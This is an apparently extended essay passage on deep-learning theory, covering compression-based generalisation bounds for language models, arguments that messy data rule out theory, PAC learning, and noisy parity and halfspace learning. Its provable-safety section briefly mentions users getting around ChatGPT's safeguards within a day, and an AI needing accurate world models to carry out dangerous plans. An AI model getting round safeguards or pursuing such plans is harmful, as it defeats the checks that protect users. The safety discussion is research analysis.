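All of these bounds are far below the loss from guessing, and the models write good prose. But the bounds rank the models in the wrong order. The 70-billion-parameter model has the lowest training loss but the worst bound, because its file is ten times as large as the smallest model's and the penalty grows with the square root of file size.

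The switch to tokens also weakened the guarantee, which now covers new continuations of passages in the data but not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most passages can continue in many ways, so a model cannot do well just by memorising what came next. They also estimated the guaranteed quantity for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But that is only four models, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well.

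### A worked example

Developers usually train larger models on more data. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound for this case. Its main quantity is the complexity C, the file size divided by the number of training tokens D. For N parameters stored in b bits each, ignoring a negligible term, C = (N/D) × b × ln 2. The bound is

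test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation loss

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The units are nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. The test loss is that of the quantised and smoothed model, on new continuations of the training passages.

The researchers give an example with 3 bits per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is then roughly 1/9, and ln V is about 11.

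| Term | Source of the cost | Size in nats |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Length of the description | 1.2 |
| Σ√C, with Σ about 0.1 | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in even guesses | 0.5 |
| Quantisation loss | Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the test loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among 7 tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among 45, compared with 50,000 for pure guessing. The description-length penalty is about 1.2 nats. It would have been about 2.6 under the earlier token bound, because there it grows with √C and C is less than 1. Finzi and colleagues improved on that bound by using the measured variation of the loss instead of its worst possible range.

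They tested the formula on the Pythia models, a public family with up to 12 billion parameters, but dropped the largest because it did not quantise properly. At 4 bits per parameter, the bound improved with model size, mostly because the training loss fell. The two largest penalties depend only on C and V, so they stayed the same. They would shrink only if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. The researchers estimated from the loss curves that the information in a model grows only with about the square root of its size, but they had no file format that achieved this.

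### Shorter codes

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found one. They describe how to repeat a model's training instead of listing its final weights. The method needs two models, a student and a teacher that learns from real data:

1. The student generates numbered batches of text, using a random seed that anyone can reuse.
2. The teacher selects one of them by a rule that makes the selected text statistically the same as the teacher's own writing.
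3. The file records the number of that batch.
4. The student trains on the batch, and the process starts again.

Anyone with the untrained student, the seed and the file can repeat the training and recover the same trained student. Each number in the file takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits. When the two models agree, almost any batch is suitable and the number is very short, so the file grows only when they differ. Its length does not depend directly on how many parameters the student has.

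For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the files came to about one bit per parameter, and this figure fell as the models grew. In the worked example, using one bit per parameter instead of three would reduce the penalty from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation would give even if it did no damage to the model. Larger models also needed shorter files to reach the same loss. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, correctly indicating that the model was beginning to memorise.

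The guarantee applies to the student, so a model trained in the ordinary way must first be used to train one. Measuring the file's length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The file doesn't have to be written, because the theorem requires only that a short file exists. Writing it would take impossibly long, since the teacher would have to search through an exponential number of batches.

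*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains a short description of a model by counting its active concepts instead of its weights. Specifying 1,000 concepts from a dictionary of 100,000 takes only about 8,100 bits, but the bound must also include the error from describing the model this way.

### Does a preference for simplicity explain generalisation?

Wilson concludes from this line of work that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." On this view, a learner can have a very flexible class of models as long as it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data, a preference Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

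Wilson's main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on each coefficient, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x but 32,768 on x¹⁵. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still use its high powers to pass through every point. This is the behavior that seemed strange in the random-label experiment, yet polynomials are not considered mysterious. Wilson also used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that is not a neural network, to reproduce the experiment's results for partly random labels.

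Ordinary networks have no such explicit penalty, so the preference must come from somewhere else. Many theorists attribute it to implicit bias in gradient descent. Wilson doubts that this bias is necessary, and cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson's explanation is that simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, and increasingly so in larger networks. The experiments are good evidence that gradient descent is not essential in small problems. They provide little evidence about language models, because nobody could find one by drawing weights at random.

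Sterkenburg and colleagues had objected that no theorem links an individual function's simplicity to good generalisation. A description-length bound does not supply one, because its guarantee comes from counting the possible short files. In a format where no file is the beginning of another, at most 1,024 files can have 10 bits or fewer, so the models they describe form a small class and the finite-class argument applies to them. A contrived format could assign its shortest files to very complicated functions, and those functions would get the same guarantee. The successful bounds show that trained networks that fit real data have short descriptions in ordinary formats.

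The theorem does not explain that discovery. The formula uses the file size measured after training, and it would hold even if every trained network were incompressible. Simon and colleagues accept that simplicity and compression capture important principles, but say that theorists must now work out how architecture and training put them into effect. The compression researchers largely agree. Finzi and colleagues say that their argument does not explain why complexity is low, and Wilson calls the stronger preference for simplicity in larger models an open question. Wilson is right that good generalisation by huge networks contradicts no existing theory, but existing theory may still give no reason to expect it.

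For language models, the generalization gap may need less explaining than the loss itself. When a model sees most of its data only once, each batch is mostly new text, so the loss on a batch just before the update is already a fair test. Finzi and colleagues note that the measured gap in such training is extremely small, so their 1.8 nats is a loose upper limit on a gap close to zero. It is harder to explain how low the loss will go, and these bounds take the training loss as given.

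### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. A language model's users raise new topics, use new slang and sometimes deliberately try to make it misbehave, and the bounds cover none of these.

Companies also fine-tune a model after its initial training, for example to hold conversations. A guarantee about predicting web text then has limited relevance. Lotfi and colleagues also found that the bound for predicting such text was looser for the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, at 4.54 bits instead of 4.28. But fine-tuning can have its own guarantees. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models that learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the original model was fixed without reference to the new training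 problems, only the change to its weights needs a description. They compressed that change, sometimes to a single number, while keeping 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies similar methods to language models that grade other outputs.

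These results still assume that future problems resemble the training problems. Zhu and colleagues offer a bound for a different kind of problem, but it requires a new sample with known answers. Since nobody used that sample to choose the model, the formula doesn't include the description length, and the result is an ordinary test-set bound.

Rare harmful outputs are a harder problem, because the bounds limit averages. To guarantee that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in a million times, even the most favourable version of the argument requires (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 0.000001 independent training examples, with no dangerous answers among them. For a model with 7 billion weights at 2 bits each, that is about ten quadrillion examples. Three million fresh test examples with no dangerous answers would be enough for 95% confidence, because the model is fixed before anyone looks at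 the test data. The guarantee would still fail if an attacker chose the questions.

### The three tests

Compression bounds predict trends better than exact values. Calculating them requires the training loss and usually the finished compressed file, so they seldom give a figure in advance, and they greatly overestimate the gap between training loss and true loss. Qiu and colleagues' bound tracked the onset of memorisation on repeated data and, like the true loss, improved with model size, but the LLaMA2 bounds ranked the models in the wrong order.

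The bounds have changed few decisions so far. Finzi and colleagues say their aim is understanding rather than new algorithms, and Qiu and colleagues leave using their bounds to improve training to future work. Engineers quantise models to make them cheaper to run and would do so without any theorem. A fresh test set gives a tighter guarantee about a particular model with much less effort.

These bounds do best on the test that the classical bounds failed, giving meaningful guarantees for models with tens of billions of parameters. The martingale argument handles the dependence between tokens, which ruled out the finite-class formula. The guarantee applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed copy of the model, but this is a modest limitation for quantised models because people use them in practice.

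## The argument that noisy real-world problems leave no room for theory

Better mathematics might one day cure the weaknesses of generalisation bounds. A more sweeping argument blames the problems that people give to networks. These problems defeat exact methods, so on this view they will defeat theory as well. No single author sets the argument out in full, but its parts are common in writing about machine learning:

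1. Many useful tasks have no compact specification. Nobody can write down the function that takes in the pixels of a photograph and tells cats from dogs.
2. The data for these tasks are noisy and incomplete. Some photographs carry the wrong label, and others show only a tail.
3. Exact solutions are intractable. Even when a task is well defined, finding the best answer can take longer than anyone can wait.
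4. People use neural networks because they work under these conditions without a theory.
5. Therefore a rigorous theory of neural networks will not arrive, or will not matter if it does.

The first four statements are mostly true. The fifth could mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

### Where the premises come from

The statistician Leo Breiman came to similar views while working as a consultant. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a project from the 1970s to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, using seven years of readings of more than 450 weather variables. It failed because the final formula raised too many false alarms. Another project aimed to detect chlorine in a chemical from its mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of the fragments that the chemical breaks into. Breiman built a decision tree, which works through a series of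 yes–no questions, and it was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the first response was "What's the model for the data?", although a decision tree doesn't have one.

Breiman later divided statisticians into two cultures. By Breiman's estimate, 98% assumed an equation for how nature produces the data and then estimated its parameters. The rest treated nature as a black box and judged a method by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman sided with the second group. In one test on recognising letters, a single decision tree misread 12.4% of the letters, while a "forest" of randomised trees, which vote on the answer, misread 3.4%. But it is very hard to trace how a forest arrives at its vote. Bradley Efron, another statistician, replied that this looked like an argument "in favor of black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". Efron later conceded that Breiman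 had been more prescient, as Boaz Barak recounts in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*.

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made a similar case about language. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Pereira, 2009) urges researchers to embrace complexity and stop acting as if their goal were to write extremely elegant theories. Its abstract, which KDnuggets (2009) reprinted, says that neat formulas like F = ma have not solved problems that involve interacting with humans.

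*The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (Sejnowski, 2020) adds an example from computer vision. Early researchers wrote programs by hand for a "blocks world" of identically painted blocks under fixed lighting. The programs did not scale up to real scenes, because the real world is "analog, noisy, uncertain, and high-dimensional".

### Three conclusions of different strength

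| Conclusion | What it rules out | Support from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| No theory of the domain | A short set of laws that tells cats from dogs | Strong |
| No worst-case guarantee | A theorem that a network will be accurate on every problem | Strong, unless the theorem restricts the problems |
| No predictive theory of the learner | A forecast of how a network's error depends on its size, data and training | Weak without a further premise |

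Decades of failed attempts to write down what a cat looks like are good evidence that vision has no compact theory. A trained network is a specification of a sort, but not a compact one. Even at two bits per weight, LLaMA2-7B takes up about 1.75 gigabytes. It is also hard to extract a theory from an accurate network. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test errors, each giving a different picture of the data.

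Noise is a weaker objection to theory than it may seem. It limits accuracy, since no method can correctly predict different outcomes for two patients with identical records. But mathematicians developed probability theory for such situations. Nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. Generalisation bounds allow for noise in the same way, however messy the source of the examples.

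Intractability is a better reason to doubt guarantees. If finding the best classifier takes exponential time on some data, no fast method can always find it. Theorists have proved such results for learning from noisy labels and for planning with incomplete information. But these results concern the hardest cases in a class. The simplex method is also very slow in its worst cases, yet theorists have explained much of its usual speed.

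The premises describe tasks. A theory of the learner describes what happens when someone trains a network on those tasks, so the argument needs a further premise to show that noisy tasks rule out such a theory.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out guarantees that a learner will predict well. Suppose each input is a string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a rule labels each one 0 or 1. There are 2^1,024 such rules. A learner sees the correct labels of 100 inputs and must predict the other 924.

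For each of those 924 inputs, exactly half of the rules that agree with the training labels give the label 0 and half give 1, so any prediction is right for half of the rules. Averaged over all these rules, every learner therefore gets 50% of the unseen inputs right. This is true of gradient descent, coin tossing, and a method that always predicts the opposite of what gradient descent does.

So nobody can guarantee low error on every problem. A guarantee of low error needs an assumption about which rules the learner will have to learn, and the theorem is no help in choosing that assumption.

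The theorem implies much less about real tasks, because it counts all the rules equally and nearly all of them are patternless. At most one rule in 1,024 has a description even ten bits shorter than the full list of its labels. Photographs and prose have regularities, and a learner that favours regular rules can do well on them. In exchange, it does badly on patternless rules, which hardly anyone wants to learn. Zachary Lipton argues in *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (KDnuggets, 2015) that real data are usually highly structured and may never resemble the worst case, so the algorithm with the best guarantee may not be the best in practice.

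The theorem also does not contradict generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. With a thousand classifiers and 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound of 2.2 percentage points holds for every source of data, even one with random labels. If the labels are random, training and test error will both be close to 50%, so the bound holds even though the classifier is useless.

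### Learning where the domain has no theory

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gives the main reply to the claim that a messy domain rules out a theory of the learner. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), he calls knowledge "theoryful" if it has a good predictive theory, as with planetary orbits, and "theoryless" if it does not, as with choosing a life partner. Which term applies depends on what the decision-maker knows. Mechanics is theoryful for a physicist but theoryless for a fish, which can still cope with the physical world without a theory of it.

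Software that flags suspicious credit-card purchases is in much the same position as the fish. There is no theory of fraud, and criminals keep inventing new kinds. Yet, as Valiant points out, theory may well guide the development of the algorithm that learns to detect it.

Valiant had proposed a theory of this kind in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes that paper as one of the key works behind the rigorous study of learning in computer science. In the standard definition of "probably approximately correct" learning, a learner succeeds on a class of rules if, for every rule in the class and every source of inputs, it has probability at least 1 − δ of finding a hypothesis whose error on new examples is at most ε. The numbers of examples and computing steps it uses may grow only polynomially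 with the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

A toy version of fraud detection shows how this works. Suppose a bank records 20 yes-or-no facts about each purchase, such as whether it took place abroad, and a purchase is fraudulent exactly when it meets every requirement on some fixed list. For each fact, the list can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ possible lists, or about 3.5 billion.

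1. **Learning.** The learner starts with every possible requirement. For each known fraud, it crosses out the requirements that the purchase does not meet. The remaining list agrees with all the examples.
2. **Bad lists.** A list with an error above ε agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).
3. **All bad lists together.** By the union bound, the chance that any bad list agrees with all the examples is at most 3²⁰e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

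n = (20 ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

About 2,500 purchases are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The calculation uses no facts about why criminals behave as they do, but it assumes that some list fits perfectly and that future purchases come from the same source. Valiant accepts that nobody should expect a learner to generalise well if the world suddenly changes.

A theory of learning can also describe intractability by identifying environments in which every learner will fail. Valiant gives the example of a neighbour who intercepts encrypted messages from a home computer. The messages contain the information, but good encryption should prevent any feasible computation from extracting it.

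Valiant's distinction shows that a theoryless domain does not rule out a theory of the learner, but not that deep networks have a useful one. The fraud example works because the class of lists is small and one of the lists is exactly right. The random-label experiment showed that ordinary networks are far from meeting the small-class condition.

A much stronger version of the argument is that what a network learns depends on its data, so if nobody can describe photographs mathematically, perhaps nobody can predict how a network will learn from them. Simon and colleagues agree that the lack of a good description of data is a serious obstacle. But a theory might need only a few facts about the data. Colebrook's formula, for example, predicts the friction in a rough pipe from a single number for its roughness, without the position of every bump. Researchers can investigate whether natural data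 have equally useful summaries, and the messiness of the data alone does not settle the question.

### Wolfram's objection

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is pessimistic about theory because of how the learner itself works. He argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that machine learning gets its power from computationally irreducible processes. No shortcut predicts the outcome of such a process, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run every step. Wolfram concludes that there will be no traditional mathematical "general science" of machine learning.

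Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid of black and white cells, where each position uses one of two simple rules to set its colour from the colours in the row before. Wolfram trained the grid to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. He switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

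The method found many solutions, and most looked too complicated to understand. A person can make a simple one by putting a single copy of one rule in the right place, but the random search normally misses it. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is which stones were available.

These experiments are good evidence that training can succeed without producing a mechanism people can follow. They are weaker evidence about large neural networks, because the systems were tiny and Wolfram expects, but has not proved, that their behaviour is irreducible. More importantly, a theory of the learner need not explain every step inside a trained network, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

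Wolfram accepts this and uses the same comparison. Irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold, and the smooth training curves of large networks suggest that these networks have some. He doubts whether the laws will describe anything people care about. People care a great deal about test error, so a law for it would answer much of the objection. A law that explained why a network gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis would be harder to find.

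*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* (2023) raises a similar worry, that mathematics may suit the natural world better than it suits networks trained by gradient descent. One reader, who had worked in molecular systems biology, replied that much of nature is hard to predict precisely too. Biologists understand cells far better than they used to, but not in the way physicists understand orbits. A theory of deep learning could be similarly imprecise and still be useful.

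### Whether a theory would matter

Proponents of the argument can fall back on the claim that networks work well enough without theory, and some of Breiman's remarks support this. According to *To theory or not to theory* (2008), Breiman argued in his 1995 essay "Reflections after Refereeing Papers for NIPS" (a leading machine-learning conference) that mathematical theory was not critical to the development of machine learning and that the field would benefit from far fewer theorems. But Breiman also wanted more scientific inquiry, which suggests that he did not think understanding was useless.

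By 2001 Breiman was crediting theory with a major advance. Vladimir Vapnik's generalisation bounds had led to the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The training examples closest to the boundary are the support vectors. When such a boundary exists, Vapnik's theorem gives

average test error ≤ (average number of support vectors) / (N − 1)

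where N is the number of training examples and the averages are over random training sets. With 10,001 examples and 300 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most 3%. Breiman reported that support vector machines were more accurate than neural networks. Deep networks have since overtaken them in vision and speech, but for some years a method that grew out of theory was among the best available. Of another successful method, which still lacked an adequate explanation, Breiman wrote: "My kingdom for some good theory."

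Theoretical arguments have also led to bad advice. Barak recalls that in 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used the statistics of flexible models to argue that the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception. They concluded that people would have to build important properties in by hand, which Barak considers completely wrong in hindsight. Barak also strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists, and expects different partial accounts to explain different aspects of it.

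Lipton explains why practitioners could get ahead of theory. Large labelled datasets reduce the risk of overfitting, and practitioners can measure typical performance directly on a test set. Theoretical guarantees usually establish only that a model will be close to the best in its class, and every model in the class may be poor. But Lipton adds that the three most valuable learning methods were arguably still linear regression, logistic regression and k-means clustering (a way of sorting data into groups), all of which theorists understand well.

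Success without a theory is weak evidence that a theory would be useless. Sejnowski, who describes the real world as messy, still expects a mathematical theory of deep learning to bring major improvements. He cites as a precedent the Fourier series, which represents a function as a sum of waves. Joseph Fourier introduced it in 1807 but could not prove that the sums converge. Engineers used it anyway, and the effort to understand it eventually led to deep results in mathematics.

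### The dispute over provable safety

The argument matters most in practice in a dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of highly capable AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees of safety, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also cites civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

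Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

Provable safety requires a theory of the domain but not of the learner, since nobody has to understand the AI system as long as the verifier can check what it does. The sceptical argument is most convincing when it denies that a theory of the domain is possible. A messy world is therefore a bigger problem for provable safety than for a theory of deep learning.

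Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the developer must still show that the world model matches the real world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones.

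Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model, and they offer three replies.

The world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system is provably safe in the model for n steps, it should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a sensible way to state a guarantee, but the result depends heavily on ε. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the guarantee is 99.9% after a thousand steps and only 37% after a million. Somebody also has to establish ε, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies there too.

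Their most interesting reply is that an AI system must predict the world well to carry out complicated dangerous plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the system's own model might be a mass of weights that nobody can audit. A guarantee also has to cover every possible plan, not just the one working plan an attacker needs.

They also say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers list the threats that worry them and study those directly. That could make many of the same assumptions explicit without the effort of a formal proof.

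Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them people do. This works if the set is narrow, but if it includes every use a person might make of a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer will be provably harmless.

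The specification raises the same difficulty as the cat example, because nobody has a precise definition of harm that covers every case. One option Dalrymple and colleagues consider is a logical specification in which neural networks recognise such concepts. The guarantee would then depend on whether those networks recognise harm correctly in new situations, so the approach would still need a theory of the learner.

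Dalrymple and colleagues expected progress in AI to make proofs easier to produce, and OpenAI's agents have since settled the Navier–Stokes blow-up question with a computer-checked proof, as Quanta Magazine reported. Better theorem proving is very useful once the model and specification are right, but it cannot show that they are right.

Dickson is extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, which leaves room for modest ones. Engineers already write safety specifications for aircraft controllers, medical software and robots that must avoid collisions, where they can describe the relevant part of the world quite well. It is realistic to aim for a proof that a controller will keep a drone inside a given region, under stated limits on the wind, but nobody knows how to prove that a chatbot's advice will never hurt anyone.

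## Learning from noisy labels

The effect of wrong labels depends on the learning problem as well as on how many labels are wrong. In one simple problem that computer scientists have studied, a tiny share of wrong labels can prevent every fast method from doing better than random guessing. In another, a learner can reproduce every error in its training data and still predict almost as well as possible. The argument from noise, however, is based on the assumption that wrong labels are a single obstacle that gets worse as their number grows.

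### Noisy parity

The parity functions in Gastpar and colleagues' impossibility proof also make a good test of noise. The learner sees strings of bits, labelled 1 when certain positions hold an odd number of 1s, and has to find the positions. Write cᵢ = 1 if position i counts and cᵢ = 0 if it does not. The label is then

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that only odd or even matters, so 1 + 1 = 0. Each labelled string is a linear equation. Here are four of them for strings of four bits:

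| Example | String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| C | 0011 | 0 | c₃ + c₄ = 0 |
| D | 0111 | 0 | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0 |

Adding C and D cancels c₃ and c₄ and leaves c₂ = 0. Then A gives c₁ = 1, B gives c₃ = 1 and C gives c₄ = 1, so positions 1, 3 and 4 count. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. It takes about n³ steps, which a computer can do quickly even when n is 1,000.

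Now suppose somebody recorded D's label as 1 by mistake. Adding C and D gives c₂ = 1, and the other equations give c₁ = c₃ = c₄ = 0. One wrong label out of four has flipped all four values. Like any wrong parity, the new one predicts no better than a coin flip, and nothing in the four equations reveals the mistake.

Longer strings make this worse, because elimination adds up more labels. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, a sum of s labels is right with probability

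½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time and the sum of ten only 50.05%. For strings of 1,000 bits, elimination typically adds up hundreds of labels. Drawing fresh batches of 1,000 examples until one contained no mistakes would take about 10¹²⁵ attempts.

The noisy data still contain enough information to identify the true parity, which agrees with about 75% of the labels, while every other parity agrees with about 50%. By the same union-bound calculation that gives the finite-class bound, about 23,000 examples are enough to pick out the true parity from all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. But nobody can check that many candidates, and the shortcut that avoids checking them fails when the labels are noisy.

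Blum and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to use far more examples than necessary so that each sum can be short. For 1,000 bits it could go as follows:

1. Split the positions into five blocks of 200 and collect about 5 × 2²⁰⁰ labelled strings.
2. Group the strings that have the same last block. In each group, pick one string and add it to all the others, labels included. The last block of every sum is now all zeros.
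3. Repeat for the next three blocks. Each surviving string is zero outside its first block and is the sum of 16 original strings.
4. Look for the string 1000…0 among the survivors. Its summed label is a guess at c₁.
5. Start again with new strings, many times, and take a majority vote. Shifting the positions round gives the other bits.

Each guess is right only 50.0008% of the time, so the vote needs billions of rounds, and the whole procedure uses more than 10⁷⁰ examples. Changing the number of blocks doesn't make it practical. With two blocks, each guess is right 62.5% of the time, but a round needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. With ten blocks, a round needs only about 2¹⁰⁰ strings, but each guess is a sum of 512 labels and is barely better than chance. The best number of blocks gives a running time of 2^(O(n/log n)), where the exponent is at most a constant times n/log n. This is faster than trying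 all 2ⁿ parities, but still too slow for long strings.

### Gradient descent on parities without noise

Gradient descent fails on large parities even when every label is correct. Blum and colleagues describe the statistical query model, in which a learner can query only approximate averages over examples, not the examples themselves. Many learning methods work this way and tolerate random noise well because averaging smooths it out, but no such method can learn parities efficiently.

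The gradient of the loss is an average of this kind. With labels written as y = +1 or −1 and squared error, the part of each gradient component that depends on the labels is proportional to the average of y·g(x), where g depends on the network's current weights. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another. If g is at most 1 in size, it follows that the squares of these averages, added up over all 2ⁿ parities, come to at most 1. With 100 bits, the typical average is therefore smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. The gradient is practically the same whichever parity is correct, so it gives training no direction to follow. Detecting the difference would take about 10³⁰ examples, whereas elimination needs little more than 100. (The calculation assumes that training gets the gradient only approximately, as it does when it estimates it from random batches.)

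Parities of only a few bits are much easier to learn. If three positions out of 100 count, there are only 161,700 candidates. A computer can test each one on a thousand examples and will almost certainly find the right one, even if a quarter of the labels are wrong. The obstacle to gradient descent shrinks too, because the typical average can now be as large as 1/400, and a few hundred thousand examples would be enough to detect it. With k relevant positions out of n, the number of candidates grows roughly as nᵏ. Theorists commonly assume that no method does much better than testing them all when the labels are noisy and the positions unknown.

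For parity, the number of relevant bits matters more than whether the labels are noisy. It is also hard to think of an everyday task that resembles a large parity. Changing any relevant bit reverses the label, but a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one pixel changes.

### Halfspaces and who chooses the errors

A halfspace is one of the simplest useful classifiers. It divides the inputs with a flat boundary and labels one side +1 and the other −1, as a single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output does. If some halfspace fits all the labels, linear programming finds one quickly. Otherwise, the difficulty of finding a good halfspace depends on how the wrong labels arise.

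| Noise | Which labels are wrong | What a fast learner can guarantee for any source of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label flips with the same probability η | Nearly the lowest possible error |
| Bounded, or Massart | An adversary picks a flip probability for each point, never above η | An error close to η |
| Adversarial | An adversary picks the wrong labels outright | Hardly better than guessing, if certain lattice problems are hard |

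Amit Daniely proved the hardness result for adversarial noise in 2016, from an assumption about random logic puzzles. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) derives it from an assumption that cryptographers have studied much more. Under either assumption, for inputs with M coordinates, no polynomial-time learner can reliably get its error noticeably below 50%, even if some halfspace has an error as low as exp(−(log M)^(1−c)), where c is any constant between 0 and 1. With c = ½ and a million coordinates, and ignoring constants, that error is about 2.4%, and it tends to zero as M grows. The result applies whatever kind of classifier the learner outputs, including a neural network.

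Tiegel's hard case is built around a hidden direction in space. The inputs form a round cloud, divided into thin bands perpendicular to this direction, and the labels alternate between +1 and −1 from one band to the next. Anyone who knows the direction can classify nearly all the points with a polynomial that changes sign between bands. Without it, the cloud looks featureless and the labels look random. Finding the direction amounts to solving noisy equations, much as in the parity problem, but with real numbers instead of bits.

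A standard trick turns the polynomial into a halfspace by adding coordinates. The circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 is curved in the coordinates x₁ and x₂, but the same equation describes a flat boundary if x₁² and x₂² are also coordinates. Adding every product of the original coordinates up to some degree likewise makes the boundary defined by Tiegel's polynomial flat.

The polynomial can change sign only a limited number of times, so it misclassifies the −1 bands at the far edges of the cloud. These rare points are the "noise". The noise is deterministic, since every point's label either always matches the best halfspace's prediction or is always the opposite.

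Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, define bounded noise by letting an adversary flip the label of each point x with an unknown probability η(x) ≤ η. If η is 30%, at least 70% of repeatedly drawn labels for any point would be right, so the adversary can make some regions noisier than others but can't make the wrong label more common than the right one at any point.

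*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) showed that this restriction is enough, by giving the first efficient learner for this kind of noise that works for every distribution of inputs. The question had been open since 1988, and before this paper no known efficient method did even slightly better than guessing. The algorithm finds a boundary whose error rate is at most about η on the points far from it, uses it to label those points, and repeats on the rest.

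The guarantee can be loose because η is the highest flip probability, and the average may be far lower. If 1% of the points have labels that flip 30% of the time and the others never flip, the true halfspace has an error of 0.3%, but the theorem guarantees only about 30%. Bounded noise is easier to handle than adversarial noise, but Tiegel notes that other researchers have used a lattice assumption to prove limits on learning under bounded noise too.

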